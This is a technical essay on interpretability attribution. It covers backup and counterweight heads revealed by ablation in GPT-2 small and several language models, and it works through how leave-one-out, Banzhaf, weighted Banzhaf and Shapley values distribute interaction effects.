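The effect after removal scores only 0.758 because it mixes backups with heads that were important all along. The AUC of 0.941 slightly overstates performance, since only 8 of the 141 heads are backups and a few wrong heads near the top hardly lower it. Average precision, which penalises such mistakes more heavily, was 0.557 for the growth ranking and 0.098 for the best intact-model score.

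As a control, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and how far they shifted the output. Removing these sets did not expose the backups, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much damage the ablation does.

They also tested whether the eight top-ranked heads produce the repair. After removing the name movers, they froze these heads at their outputs from the intact model, so the heads could not respond to the loss. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads and 0.03 for the eight heads with the largest effects after removal. The results were less clear in a different test, which measured how closely a partial circuit matches the full model's response to losing the name movers. Adding the eight top-ranked heads cut the mismatch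 from 0.47 to 0.24, but adding the heads with the largest effects after removal cut it to 0.18.

The evidence from other models is encouraging but weaker, because there is no list of known backups for them. Gong and colleagues added heads to incomplete circuits of induction heads in eight models from six architecture families. Heads chosen by conditional co-ablation beat random heads in all eight models, but beat the model's next induction heads in only five. In a separate comparison, the growth score agreed in direction with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests on four mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123.

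The method also requires a list of main heads to remove. If two heads compensate for each other perfectly, removing either one alone has no effect, so the experimenter doesn't know where to start. Testing every pair would take 10,296 ablations in GPT-2 small and more than half a million in a model with 1,024 heads.

### Why a perfect backup looks irrelevant

More careful measurements of single heads would not solve this problem. Gong and colleagues prove it with a small example. Let q be 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they are gone, and let a be the activation of a backup head b. The output is

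q + (1 − q) × a

Another head, n, does not appear in the formula, so it is irrelevant. Both b and n have an activation of 1, and ablating either head sets its activation to 0.

In the intact model q is 1, so the output is 1 whatever a is. Removing either b or n therefore changes nothing. The derivative of the output with respect to a is 1 − q = 0, the same as for n. The two heads have equal activations, derivatives and single-ablation effects, so any score calculated from these three measurements must be the same for both.

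Removing the main heads sets q = 0, so the output equals a. The output is still 1, because b now supplies it. Removing b as well lowers the output to 0, while removing n still changes nothing. We can therefore distinguish the backup head from the irrelevant one only by measuring with the main heads removed.

The formula is the two-way OR from the previous section, since q + (1 − q) × a = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − a). The proof also shows that activations and derivatives fail in the same case as leave-one-out. It does not cover everything we could learn from an intact model. For example, we could see from the weights that b has a path to the output and n does not, and the mixed second derivative with respect to q and a is −1 for b and 0 for n. Real backups are also rarely completely dormant, which may be why single ablation did slightly better than guessing in GPT-2 small.

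### Backups or counterweights

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that apparent self-repair comes from parts that already push against the answer in the intact model, in proportion to a signal from an earlier part. Removing the earlier part also removes this opposition, so performance falls less than expected. They call such a part a counterweight, whereas the word "backup" suggests a part that switches on when another fails.

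A full ablation can't distinguish the two explanations because it measures the response at only one point. Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two core neurons that carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. They then varied these neurons' activation by degrees, using a dose λ. At λ = 1 the activation is normal, at λ = −1 it is the value from the opposite version of the statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between.

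A part that switches on only after a loss should stay flat and then rise. A counterweight should respond steadily:

contribution of part r = own contribution + γ × λ

The slope γ is negative for a counterweight and positive for a part that passes the signal on. Of 81 units that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at three doses and used them to predict the results at two doses in between. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

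The same test on GPT-2 small changed the signal from two of the three name movers. Ten heads in the known circuit could receive that signal, and seven responded linearly, all in the direction that opposed the change. Five of the seven were backup name movers, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to a head that earlier researchers had found to suppress whatever word the model is currently predicting.

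These results undermine the inference that a head whose effect grew after the ablation was dormant before it. A head with an own contribution of 0.5 and a slope of −0.4 would contribute 0.1 in the intact model and 0.5 when λ = 0. It would look like a dormant backup, and conditional co-ablation would rank it highly, even though it was responding to the signal all along.

The new explanation does not remove the error in the leave-one-out total. We can compare the earlier backup with a counterweight that subtracts 7 from a main part's contribution of 10:

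| | Backup | Counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Main part alone | 10 | 10 |
| Other part alone | 7 | 0 |
| Both parts | 10 | 3 |
| Leave-one-out score, main part | 3 | 3 |
| Leave-one-out score, other part | 0 | −7 |
| Sum of the scores | 3 | −4 |
| Total effect | 10 | 3 |

Removing the main part causes a drop of 3 in both cases, so we can't distinguish a backup from a counterweight by this measurement alone. The interaction term is −7 for both pairs, so the single-removal effects in each pair sum to 7 less than the total effect. The pairs differ in their total effect and in the effect of removing the other part from the intact model.

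Gong and colleagues' freezing test fits both explanations, since freezing a counterweight keeps its opposition in place after the main part is removed. Their joint ablation is more informative, because a pure counterweight does nothing once its signal is gone, and removing it too would do no further harm. In GPT-2 small, removing the backups along with the name movers did much more damage than removing the name movers alone, so at least some backups must contribute positively when the name movers are absent. A head with a positive contribution of its own and a negative slope would fit both groups' results.

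Some parts may still be true backups, which have almost no link to the signal in the intact model and activate only after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule this out, and two of the backup name movers they tested had slopes too close to zero to classify. Their measurements at in-between doses show a smooth response but do not establish that it is linear, and a quadratic curve predicted them better than a straight line did. The GPT-2 test covers only ten heads, and two of them no longer qualify without the measurements at the normal dose.

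Replacing an activation with its average over many prompts removes varying amounts of signal. For one of the two name movers, the average fell outside the range between the normal and opposite values in 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for the other. Figures such as the 0.28 loss and the factor of 1.9 therefore depend on the kind of ablation as well as on the heads.

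## How much of a joint effect the Banzhaf value distributes

Leave-one-out gives two passages a score of 1 each if the model needs both, and 0 each if either is enough. The Banzhaf value gives each passage 1/2 in both cases, because it averages the passage's effect with and without the other. Its scores always add up to the total effect when there are two passages, but often don't when there are three or more.

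### The share of each interaction term

The Banzhaf value is linear, so we can work out its score for one interaction term at a time. Suppose group T produces an effect of m(T) when all its members are present, and nothing otherwise. To score one member, imagine tossing a fair coin for every other participant to decide whether that participant is present. All 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets of companions are then equally likely, so the member's Banzhaf value is its average contribution over the tosses. (Coins with other probabilities would give different scores.)

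The member contributes m(T) if the other |T| − 1 members are all present, and nothing otherwise. The chance that |T| − 1 coins all land heads is 1/2^(|T|−1), so

each member's Banzhaf score from T = m(T) / 2^(|T|−1)

Ryzák and Kroupa (2026), in *A Tractable Class of Cooperative Games Defined by Directed Networks*, prove this by counting. Each member of T has 2^(n−1) possible sets of companions, and 2^(n−|T|) of them contain the rest of T. The fraction is therefore 1/2^(|T|−1), which does not depend on the number of participants outside T.

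The group has |T| members, so together they receive |T|/2^(|T|−1) of their interaction term. Adding up all the groups gives

sum of Banzhaf values = Σ [|T| / 2^(|T|−1)] × m(T)

error in the sum = Σ [|T| / 2^(|T|−1) − 1] × m(T)

Both sums run over the non-empty groups T ⊆ N. In *Applied Cooperative Game Theory*, Casajus, Kohl and Näther (2013) compare the Banzhaf value with the Shapley value, which gives each member of T m(T)/|T| and so distributes every term exactly once.

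| Size of group | Each member's Banzhaf score, as a fraction of m(T) | Banzhaf total for the group | Leave-one-out total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 5/16 | 5 |
| 10 | 1/512 | about 0.02 | 10 |

For groups of one or two, 2^(|T|−1) equals |T|, so the Banzhaf and Shapley values divide the term in the same way. If an outcome has no interaction terms for groups larger than two, the Banzhaf values sum to the total effect, however many participants there are. For example, if agents rate each other and a team's value is the sum of the ratings between its members, each rating is a two-way AND, and both values give half of it to each of the two agents.

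The shortfall grows quickly with group size. If a model needs ten passages to complete a calculation, the Banzhaf values sum to about a fiftieth of the effect. Each passage matters only when the other nine are present, but the Banzhaf value averages its effect over all subsets of those nine. Most of these subsets are missing about half of the nine, so the calculation fails with or without the passage.

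### Why an OR gets the same scores as an AND

A participant changes the outcome of an n-way AND only if all the others are present, and of an n-way OR only if all the others are absent. In both cases, that is one of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ settings of the others, so each participant's Banzhaf value is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of the total effect, and the values sum to n/2ⁿ⁻¹ of it. For ten participants, the sum is about 2%, whether they are ten copies of a passage that states the answer or ten passages that the model needs together.

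The interaction terms give the same result. In a three-way OR, a participant's single term is +1, its two pair terms are −1 each and the three-way term is +1, so its Banzhaf value is 1 − 2 × ½ + ¼ = ¼. For n participants, the sum is (1 − ½)ⁿ⁻¹, compared with (1 − 1)ⁿ⁻¹ for leave-one-out.

AND and OR match because the Banzhaf value treats presence and absence symmetrically. Recall the reversed outcome w(S) = v(N) − v(N∖S), the loss when the members of S leave. Participant i's marginal contribution to S under w is

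w(S∪i) − w(S) = v(N∖S) − v(N∖(S∪i))

The right-hand side is what i adds, under the original outcome v, to the set of all participants outside S∪i. Reversing the outcome therefore replaces each S with that set. The Banzhaf value gives both sets the same weight, so i's score doesn't change. Since reversing an OR produces an AND, the two have the same scores.

Abe (2026), in *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games*, calls this property self-duality. In a vote, v describes which groups can pass a proposal and w which groups can block one. A self-dual measure gives a voter the same power in both. Abe studies the Shapley–Shubik index, which is the Shapley value applied to voting. It is self-dual too, because it gives equal weight to a set and its complement among the other voters. Leave-one-out isn't self-dual, since reversing the outcome turns it into add-one-in.

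Self-duality also means that, unlike with leave-one-out, we can't predict the direction of the Banzhaf error from whether contributions grow or shrink as others join. Reversing an outcome turns growing contributions into shrinking ones but leaves the Banzhaf values and the total effect unchanged, so the error stays the same.

Banzhaf values can sum to less or more than the total effect, even when an agent's contribution never shrinks as other agents join. For a three-way AND, the sum is 1/4 too low. For an example where the sum is too high, suppose three agents produce 0 alone, 1 in any pair and 2 all together. Each agent adds 0 to the empty set and 1 to any other set of agents, so its Banzhaf value is 3/4. The three values sum to 9/4, which is 1/4 more than the total effect of 2.

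### Majorities and other thresholds

The Banzhaf values in the last example add up to more than the total effect because the three-way interaction term is negative. The three pair terms of +1 sum to 3, and the three-way term of −1 reduces the total effect to 2. The Banzhaf value distributes the pair terms in full but only three quarters of the three-way term.

The same happens in the three-member committee that decides by majority. The pair terms are again +1 each, but here the three-way term is −2 because the terms must sum to the total effect, which is 1. The Banzhaf sum is 3 − ¾ × 2 = 3/2.

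In a majority vote, the gap between the sum of the Banzhaf scores and the total effect grows with the number of voters. With 101 voters, each is decisive only when the other 100 split evenly, which has a probability of about 0.08 if everyone votes by coin toss. The 101 scores therefore sum to about 8, although the total effect is 1. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2012) gives the probability as approximately √(2/(πn)) for an odd number n of voters. The n scores therefore sum to about √(2n/π), which grows without limit as n increases.

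How wrong can the sum get? Suppose the outcome is always 0 or 1, the total effect is 1, and adding a participant never lowers the outcome. When we add up all the Banzhaf values, v(S) appears with a plus sign once for each participant in S and with a minus sign once for each participant outside it. This gives

sum of Banzhaf values = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ (2|S| − n) × v(S), summed over all S ⊆ N

The sum of the Banzhaf values is largest under majority rule, where v(S) is 1 if S contains more than half of the participants and 0 if it contains fewer than half.

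We can find the smallest sum by having the participants join in the order 1, 2, …, n, then in the order 2, 3, …, n, 1, and so on until each has gone first. No two of these n orders have the same participant joining the same set. Each order must contain a step where the outcome rises from 0 to 1, so there are at least n decisive steps. Each adds 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ to the sum, so the sum is at least n/2ⁿ⁻¹. Pure AND and OR effects have exactly this sum, so they produce the largest possible shortfall. With ten participants, the Banzhaf sum ranges from about 0.02 to 2.46, compared with 0 to 10 for leave-one-out.

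Excess totals matter when the scores represent blame. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) simulates four agents that move through a graph and choose between an upper and a lower level at each step. The team earns a reward if at least m agents choose the lower level and is penalized otherwise. All four agents always choose the upper level, so the team is always penalized. The outcome to explain is how much the team would gain if the agents chose optimally. An agent counts as present when it corrects its choices.

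| Agents required (m) | Each agent's Banzhaf share of the blame | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 3/2 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 3/2 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

The table comes from counting how often exactly m − 1 of the other three agents are present. When two agents must change, the Banzhaf values add up to 50% more than the team's loss, and Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that the rule can over-blame agents. But correcting any one agent alone gains nothing in this case, so a test of single corrections assigns no blame. The Banzhaf value does detect the threshold effect, which leave-one-out and add-one-in both miss.

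### A mixed case: (A or B) and C

Real tasks often combine AND and OR interactions. Suppose passages A and B both name the company that built a bridge, and passage C gives the company's address. The model answers correctly if it has C and at least one of A and B.

| Participant | Leave-one-out | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| B | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| C | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
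| Sum | 1 | 5/4 | 1 |

Passage A matters only when C is present and B is absent, which is one of the four possible combinations of B and C. Likewise, B matters only when C is present and A is absent. Passage C matters in three of the four combinations of A and B, those where at least one of them is present.

The interaction terms are +1 for A and C, +1 for B and C, and −1 for all three. The Banzhaf value distributes only three quarters of the negative term, so the Banzhaf values sum to 1/4 too much. Leave-one-out scores have the correct sum, but A and B each score 0, although deleting both would make the answer wrong. Dividing the Banzhaf values by 5/4 would make them sum to 1. C would still score three times as much as A, whereas it scores four times as much under the Shapley value.

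This pattern also occurs within more complicated outcomes. Ryzák and Kroupa study networks in which agents rate each other between 0 and 1. A group's value is the sum of the ratings between its members, plus the lowest rating that each member receives from anyone outside the group. Suppose agent 1 receives 0.4 from agent 2 and 0.8 from agent 3, and there are no other ratings. Agent 1 is worth 0.4 alone and 1.2 with either or both of the others, while agents 2 and 3 are worth nothing without agent 1. The outcome is 0.4 for agent 1 plus a joint effect of 0.8 that needs agent 1 and at least one of the others. The Banzhaf values are 1.0, 0.2 and 0.2. They sum to 1.4, which exceeds the total of 1.2 by a quarter of the joint effect.

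Errors in the Banzhaf values can cancel when they go in opposite directions, as they can for leave-one-out. If the (A or B) and C outcome also includes a separate three-way AND effect among three other participants, the Banzhaf values sum to 5/4 + 3/4 = 2, which is the correct total.

### Merging two participants into one

The Banzhaf value has a different additive property, called 2-efficiency. If we merge two participants into one, so that they always join and leave together, the merged participant's score equals the sum of the two original scores. This property goes back to Lehrer (1988), *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value*.

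The proof takes one line of algebra. Let S be any set that contains neither i nor j. Participant i can join S or S∪j, and participant j can join S or S∪i. The four contributions are

[v(S∪i) − v(S)] + [v(S∪i∪j) − v(S∪j)] + [v(S∪j) − v(S)] + [v(S∪i∪j) − v(S∪i)] = 2 × [v(S∪i∪j) − v(S)]

The bracket on the right is what the merged pair adds to S. The factor of 2 cancels because merging halves the number of sets to average over, from 2ⁿ⁻¹ to 2ⁿ⁻².

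Nowak (1997), in *On an Axiomatization of the Banzhaf Value without the Additivity Axiom*, uses 2-efficiency to derive the scores for an AND without counting any sets. Under 2-efficiency, two participants' scores add up to the score they would receive if merged into one. A participant acting alone scores the full effect of 1. Merging the two members of a two-way AND gives this case, so their scores add up to 1 and each receives 1/2. Merging two members of a three-way AND leaves a two-way AND, so their scores add up to 1/2 and each receives 1/4. Each extra member halves the individual scores again.

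However, 2-efficiency doesn't protect the other participants. Merging two members of a three-way AND raises the third member's score from 1/4 to 1/2:

| Rule | The two members, separately | Third member | Sum | The two members, merged | Third member | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 + 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4 + 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley | 1/3 + 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

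The Banzhaf total rises from 3/4 to 1, entirely because the third member's score rises. In the (A or B) and C example, merging A and B instead lowers the total from 5/4 to 1, because C's score falls from 3/4 to 1/2 while the pair's stays at 1/2.

These changes also explain why the scores of France, Germany and Belgium in the 1958 Council of Ministers add up to more than their power as a bloc. A bloc of France and Germany would have had a power of 5/8, the sum of their scores. But once they vote together, Belgium's power falls from 3/16 to 1/8, so adding Belgium raises the bloc's power to 3/4 rather than 13/16.

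The total therefore depends on how a researcher divides the input into participants. Suppose a model needs all ten sentences of a prompt. If each sentence is a participant, the Banzhaf values sum to about 0.02. If the researcher groups the sentences into two passages of five, the values sum to 1, although the prompt and the model's answer haven't changed. Naudot and colleagues warn against comparing scores from different groupings, because a new grouping creates a new game.

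Shapley values always add up to the total effect, but they still depend on how the researcher divides the text into units. If a model needs two passages and the researcher cuts one of them into two necessary halves, that passage's combined Shapley credit rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the uncut passage's credit falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Under the Banzhaf value, the two halves still receive 1/2 in total, and the uncut passage falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

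In *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value*, Casajus (2010) proves that only the Banzhaf value combines 2-efficiency with the requirement that a participant who adds the same amount to every set receives that amount. Attributions with both properties therefore may not add up to the total effect.

### When positive and negative contributions cancel

In the cases so far, adding a participant has never lowered the outcome. When it can, the Banzhaf values may all be zero, as they are in an example from Naudot and colleagues. The example has three features, and the outcome is 1 only when one or two of them are present. The interaction terms are +1 for each feature, −1 for each pair and 0 for the trio. Because no group larger than two has a nonzero term, the Banzhaf total must equal the total effect, which is zero. Leave-one-out gives each feature −1, for an incorrect total of −3.

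A small change to the example makes the Banzhaf total wrong as well. Let the outcome be 1 if an odd number of the three features are present and 0 if an even number are. The total effect is now 1. Each feature raises the outcome by 1 when an even number of the others are present and lowers it by 1 when an odd number are. Each case covers two of the four combinations of the other features, so every Banzhaf value is still zero, and the values sum to 0 instead of 1. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/3, because a feature raises the outcome if it is added first or third and lowers it if it is added second.

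With four or more participants, Shapley values can fail to detect an interaction too. *What Semivalues Cannot See* (Fried, 2026) gives an example in which participants a and b together add 1 to the outcome, as do c and d, but a and c together subtract 1, as do b and d. No participant has an effect alone, and the total effect is zero. Each participant belongs to one pair that adds 1 and one that subtracts 1, so its score is zero under leave-one-out, add-one-in, Banzhaf and Shapley. Fried proves that this cannot happen with fewer than four participants, or when adding a participant never lowers the outcome. To find such a pattern, an experimenter has to measure pairs directly, for example by testing a and b without c and d.

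## Why only the Shapley weights always distribute the whole effect

The Banzhaf value uses fair coin tosses to decide who is present, but the coins could also be biased. Suppose each participant is present independently with probability p, and let g(p) be the expected outcome. Nobody is present at p = 0 and everybody is present at p = 1, so g goes from v(∅) to v(N), and g(1) − g(0) is the total effect. The add-one-in, Banzhaf and leave-one-out totals are the slopes of g at p = 0, 1/2 and 1, and the slope at a single point need not equal the total effect.

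### Three rules as three points on one curve

The weighted Banzhaf value is a participant's average marginal contribution when each of the others is present with probability p:

weighted Banzhaf value of i at p = Σ p^|S| (1 − p)^(n−1−|S|) × [v(S∪i) − v(S)], summed over all S ⊆ N∖i

To connect these values to the curve, give each participant i its own probability xᵢ. The expected outcome is then

xᵢ × (expected outcome with i present) + (1 − xᵢ) × (expected outcome with i absent)

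If xᵢ increases while the other probabilities stay fixed, the expected outcome changes at a rate equal to the first bracket minus the second. That difference is i's average marginal contribution, which is its weighted Banzhaf value when all the probabilities equal p. Increasing p increases all n probabilities together, so the rates add up:

sum of the weighted Banzhaf values at p = g′(p)

Guillermo Owen introduced this function of n separate probabilities in 1972 and called it the multilinear extension. *Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value* (Owen, 1975) showed that its derivatives give the Banzhaf values when every probability is 1/2. *Semivalues* (Carreras and Giménez, 2010) describes how a participant joins the empty set at p = 0, which gives its add-one-in score, and joins everyone else at p = 1, which gives its leave-one-out score. The add-one-in, Banzhaf and leave-one-out totals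 are therefore g′(0), g′(1/2) and g′(1).

The model that needs passage C and at least one of A and B answers correctly with probability g(p) = p × [1 − (1 − p)²] = 2p² − p³, which has slope 4p − 3p². The slope is 0 at p = 0. At p = 1/2 it is 5/4, the Banzhaf total from the previous section, and at p = 1 it is 1, the leave-one-out total.

For an n-way AND, g(p) = pⁿ and the slope is npⁿ⁻¹. For an n-way OR, g(p) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ and the slope is n(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. With five participants, the curves look like this:

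| p | AND: expected outcome | AND: slope | OR: expected outcome | OR: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (add-one-in) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.763 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 (Banzhaf) | 0.031 | 0.31 | 0.969 | 0.31 |
| 0.75 | 0.237 | 1.58 | 0.999 | 0.02 |
| 1 (leave-one-out) | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The AND curve rises mostly near the right-hand end, and the OR curve near the left-hand end. Both are fairly flat in the middle, where the Banzhaf value measures them.

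Other curves are steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Carreras and Giménez give the example of Catalonia's parliament from 2003 to 2007, where five parties had 46, 42, 23, 15 and 9 seats and a majority needed 68. The interaction terms give g(p) = 2p² + 2p³ − 5p⁴ + 2p⁵. No party could pass a bill alone, and none could block a bill that all the others supported, so the slope is 0 at both ends. At p = 1/2 the slope is 13/8, although the total effect is 1.

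A smooth curve that rises by 1 between p = 0 and p = 1 must have a slope of 1 somewhere in that range. So for any one outcome, some p gives weighted Banzhaf values with the correct total. But the right p is about 0.67 for a five-way AND, 0.77 for a ten-way AND and 0.33 for a five-way OR, so an experimenter would need to know the kind of interaction before choosing p.

### The average slope always equals the rise

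A car's average speed over an hour gives the distance it covered, even if its speed varied. Similarly, the average of g′(p) over all p from 0 to 1 is g(1) − g(0), whatever the shape of the curve. So if we average each participant's weighted Banzhaf values over p, the averages sum to the total effect.

These averages are the Shapley values. A set of s companions has a weight of pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ at each p, and its average weight is

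∫₀¹ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ dp = s!(n − s − 1)! / n!

which is the weight in the Shapley formula.

We can reach the same result by considering arrival times, as *Value Theory Without Efficiency* (Dubey, Neyman and Weber, 1979) also does. Suppose each participant arrives independently at a uniformly random time between 0 and 1. All orders are then equally likely, so a participant's expected contribution on arrival is its Shapley value. If participant i arrives at time p, each of the others is already there with probability p, so i's expected contribution is its weighted Banzhaf value at p. Its Shapley value is therefore the average of its weighted Banzhaf values over all p from 0 to 1.

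The average is the Shapley value because all participants share the same p. If each participant drew its own probability at random, each would be present half the time, independently of the others, and the average would be the Banzhaf value. Leech compares the two for voting in *Power Indices And Probabilistic Voting Assumptions* and concludes that the Shapley–Shubik index needs stronger assumptions about voters' probabilities.

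Reliability engineers use the same two measures. A series system works only if all its components work, which is an AND, and a parallel system works if at least one does, which is an OR. If each component works with probability p, the system works with probability g(p). *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) compares two measures of a component's importance. Birnbaum's measure sets p to 1/2, while Barlow and Proschan's averages over all p from 0 to 1. *Computing system signatures through reliability functions* (2012) points out that Barlow and Proschan's measure is the Shapley value when the components have independent, identically distributed lifetimes.

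The average over p also gives a way to estimate Shapley values. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, calculate the add-one-in and leave-one-out scores exactly and sample sets at equally spaced values of p in between. They combine the results with Simpson's rule, a standard formula for estimating an integral from a few points. They use at least 11 points, but even three give a useful formula:

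Shapley value ≈ (add-one-in score + 4 × Banzhaf value + leave-one-out score) / 6

The formula is exact when no interaction term involves more than four participants. In the (A or B) and C example, passage A's scores of 0, 1/4 and 0 give 1/6, and passage C's scores of 0, 3/4 and 1 give 2/3. Both results match the Shapley values in the previous section. But for a five-way AND, the results sum to 25/24 instead of 1.

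### Every semivalue is a mixture over p

The Shapley value gives every p equal weight, but we could weight them differently. Dubey and colleagues wanted to know which rules remain if we drop efficiency from Shapley's axioms. They were interested in rules that measure a player's prospects in a game, whereas efficiency is a natural requirement for fair division. They kept linearity and symmetry, along with two other conditions:

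- If adding a participant never lowers the outcome, no score is negative.
- If every participant always adds a fixed amount, each one's score is that amount.

A rule that satisfies all four is a semivalue. Dubey and colleagues prove that every semivalue is an average of weighted Banzhaf values, with p following some probability distribution between 0 and 1. Each distribution gives a different semivalue.

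The theorem covers rules that apply consistently to any number of participants, so adding a null participant must leave everyone else's score unchanged. Li and Yu's *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values* gives an example of weights that fail this test. With three participants, a rule could average each one's contribution over the two sets that contain exactly one of the others, giving no weight to the empty set or to the set of both others. When a null participant joins, it can be added to or left out of each of these zero-weight sets. The empty set then becomes sets of zero and one members, and the set of both others becomes sets of two and three. Sets of all four sizes must therefore have zero weight, which is impossible because the weights for four participants have to add up to 1.

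Dubey and colleagues give two proofs, one of which explains where p comes from. A semivalue adds participant i to a random set of companions, and the probability of each set depends only on its size, so swapping one companion for another doesn't change the probability. Bruno de Finetti proved that an endless sequence of yes-or-no events with this property behaves as if someone first chose p at random and then, for each event, tossed a coin that lands on "yes" with probability p. Here each event is whether a particular companion is present, and the sequence can be endless because the rule must work for any number of participants.

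### Why the mixture has to be uniform

Suppose t participants produce an AND effect worth 1. A member contributes only if the other t − 1 are present, which has probability pᵗ⁻¹. If E[ ] denotes the average over the distribution of p, each member's score is E[pᵗ⁻¹], so

sum of the scores for a t-way AND = t × E[pᵗ⁻¹]

An efficient semivalue must make this sum equal 1 for groups of every size. This requires

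E[p] = 1/2, E[p²] = 1/3, E[p³] = 1/4, and so on.

These averages are the moments of the distribution. The uniform distribution has these moments, because the integral of pᵏ from 0 to 1 is 1/(k + 1). No other distribution on [0, 1] has them, because polynomials can approximate any continuous function on this interval as closely as we like. The moments therefore determine the average of every continuous function, and so the distribution itself. The Shapley value is the uniform mixture, so it is the only efficient semivalue.

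The first two conditions alone exclude every weighted Banzhaf value. They require p to have a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, but a weighted Banzhaf value uses a fixed p, which has a variance of zero. The ordinary Banzhaf value distributes pair effects correctly because it meets the first condition, but it fails the second.

The three-point Simpson formula shows why the proof needs groups of every size. It is a semivalue with p equal to 0 with probability 1/6, 1/2 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/6. Its first three moments are correct, so it distributes AND effects correctly for groups of up to four. But its fourth moment is 5/24 instead of 1/5, and for a ten-way AND the scores sum to about 1.68. For a fixed number n of participants, the first n − 1 moments determine all the weights, so with four or fewer participants this formula is the Shapley value.

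*Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) proves that two semivalues are identical if their scores have the same sum for every outcome. These sums therefore identify a semivalue even when they differ from the total effect. The moments also explain this, because the sums for AND effects determine all of them.

### Which set sizes the other mixtures favour

A weighted Banzhaf value puts most of its weight on sets that contain about a fraction p of the other participants. With 101 participants and p = 0.8, the mean set size is 80 and the standard deviation is 4, so roughly 95% of the weight is on sets of 72 to 88 participants.

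Kwon and Zou's Beta Shapley values spread the weight more widely. They choose p from a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

p^(β−1) × (1 − p)^(α−1)

When α and β are both 1, the distribution is uniform and the result is the Shapley value. Raising α while β stays at 1 gives more weight to small sets. Raising β while α stays at 1 gives more weight to large sets, and the scores move towards leave-one-out. Kwon and Zou prefer small sets for valuing training data, because one example's contribution to a large set is hard to distinguish from noise.

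| Rule | Value of p | Sets with the most weight | Sum for a five-way AND | Sum for a five-way OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-one-in | 0 | the empty set | 0 | 5 |
| Beta Shapley, α = 4, β = 1 | mostly low | small | 0.07 | 2.5 |
| Weighted Banzhaf | 0.2 | about a fifth of the others | 0.01 | 2.05 |
| Banzhaf | 0.5 | about half of the others | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Shapley | uniform from 0 to 1 | all sizes equally | 1 | 1 |
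| Weighted Banzhaf | 0.8 | about four fifths of the others | 2.05 | 0.01 |
| Beta Shapley, α = 1, β = 4 | mostly high | large | 2.5 | 0.07 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | all the others | 5 | 0 |

Replacing p with 1 − p swaps the AND and OR columns. A semivalue therefore gives AND and OR effects the same scores if its distribution of p is symmetric about 1/2, whether or not those scores add up to the total effect.

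### What a correct total leaves out

The uniform distribution is symmetric about 1/2, so the Shapley value cannot distinguish an AND from an OR. It gives each member 1/n of the effect in both cases. The same scores also fit other outcomes, as these four examples with five participants show:

| What produces the outcome | Each Shapley value | Outcome with all five | After removing one | After removing three |
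|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five together (AND) | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Any three of the five | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Any one of the five (OR) | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each adds 0.2 independently | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The scores sum to 1 in every row, but a developer who expects removing one participant to lower the outcome by 0.2 will be right only in the last row.

The four curves of g(p) all rise from 0 to 1, but their shapes differ. Averaging the slope keeps the total rise and loses the shape. An experimenter who estimates Shapley values with Liu and colleagues' method could look at the scores at each p before averaging them, which would extend the earlier comparison of add-one-in and leave-one-out scores to the values of p in between. These in-between scores may be rough, though, because for 20 features the method's default settings spread 100 sampled sets over nine such values.

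Even exact scores at every p do not identify which participants work together. Suppose a and b produce an AND effect worth 1, and c and d produce another worth 1. In a second system, the pairs are a with c and b with d. Each participant belongs to one pair in each system, so its weighted Banzhaf value is p in both, and every semivalue gives the two systems identical scores. Fried proves that all the semivalues together determine only the sum of each participant's interaction terms at each group size.

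Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* that Shapley values alone do not always determine the best order in which to add participants, meaning the order that keeps the outcomes along the way as high as possible. With three or more participants, the best order can change while every Shapley value stays the same.

Efficiency is also easy to achieve outside the semivalues. Liu and colleagues describe the equal surplus solution, which gives each participant its add-one-in score and then divides the rest of the total effect equally. If a model needs two passages and a third has no effect, all the add-one-in scores are 0 and each passage receives 1/3 of the total effect. The scores add up to the total effect, but the irrelevant passage gets as much credit as each of the two the model needs.

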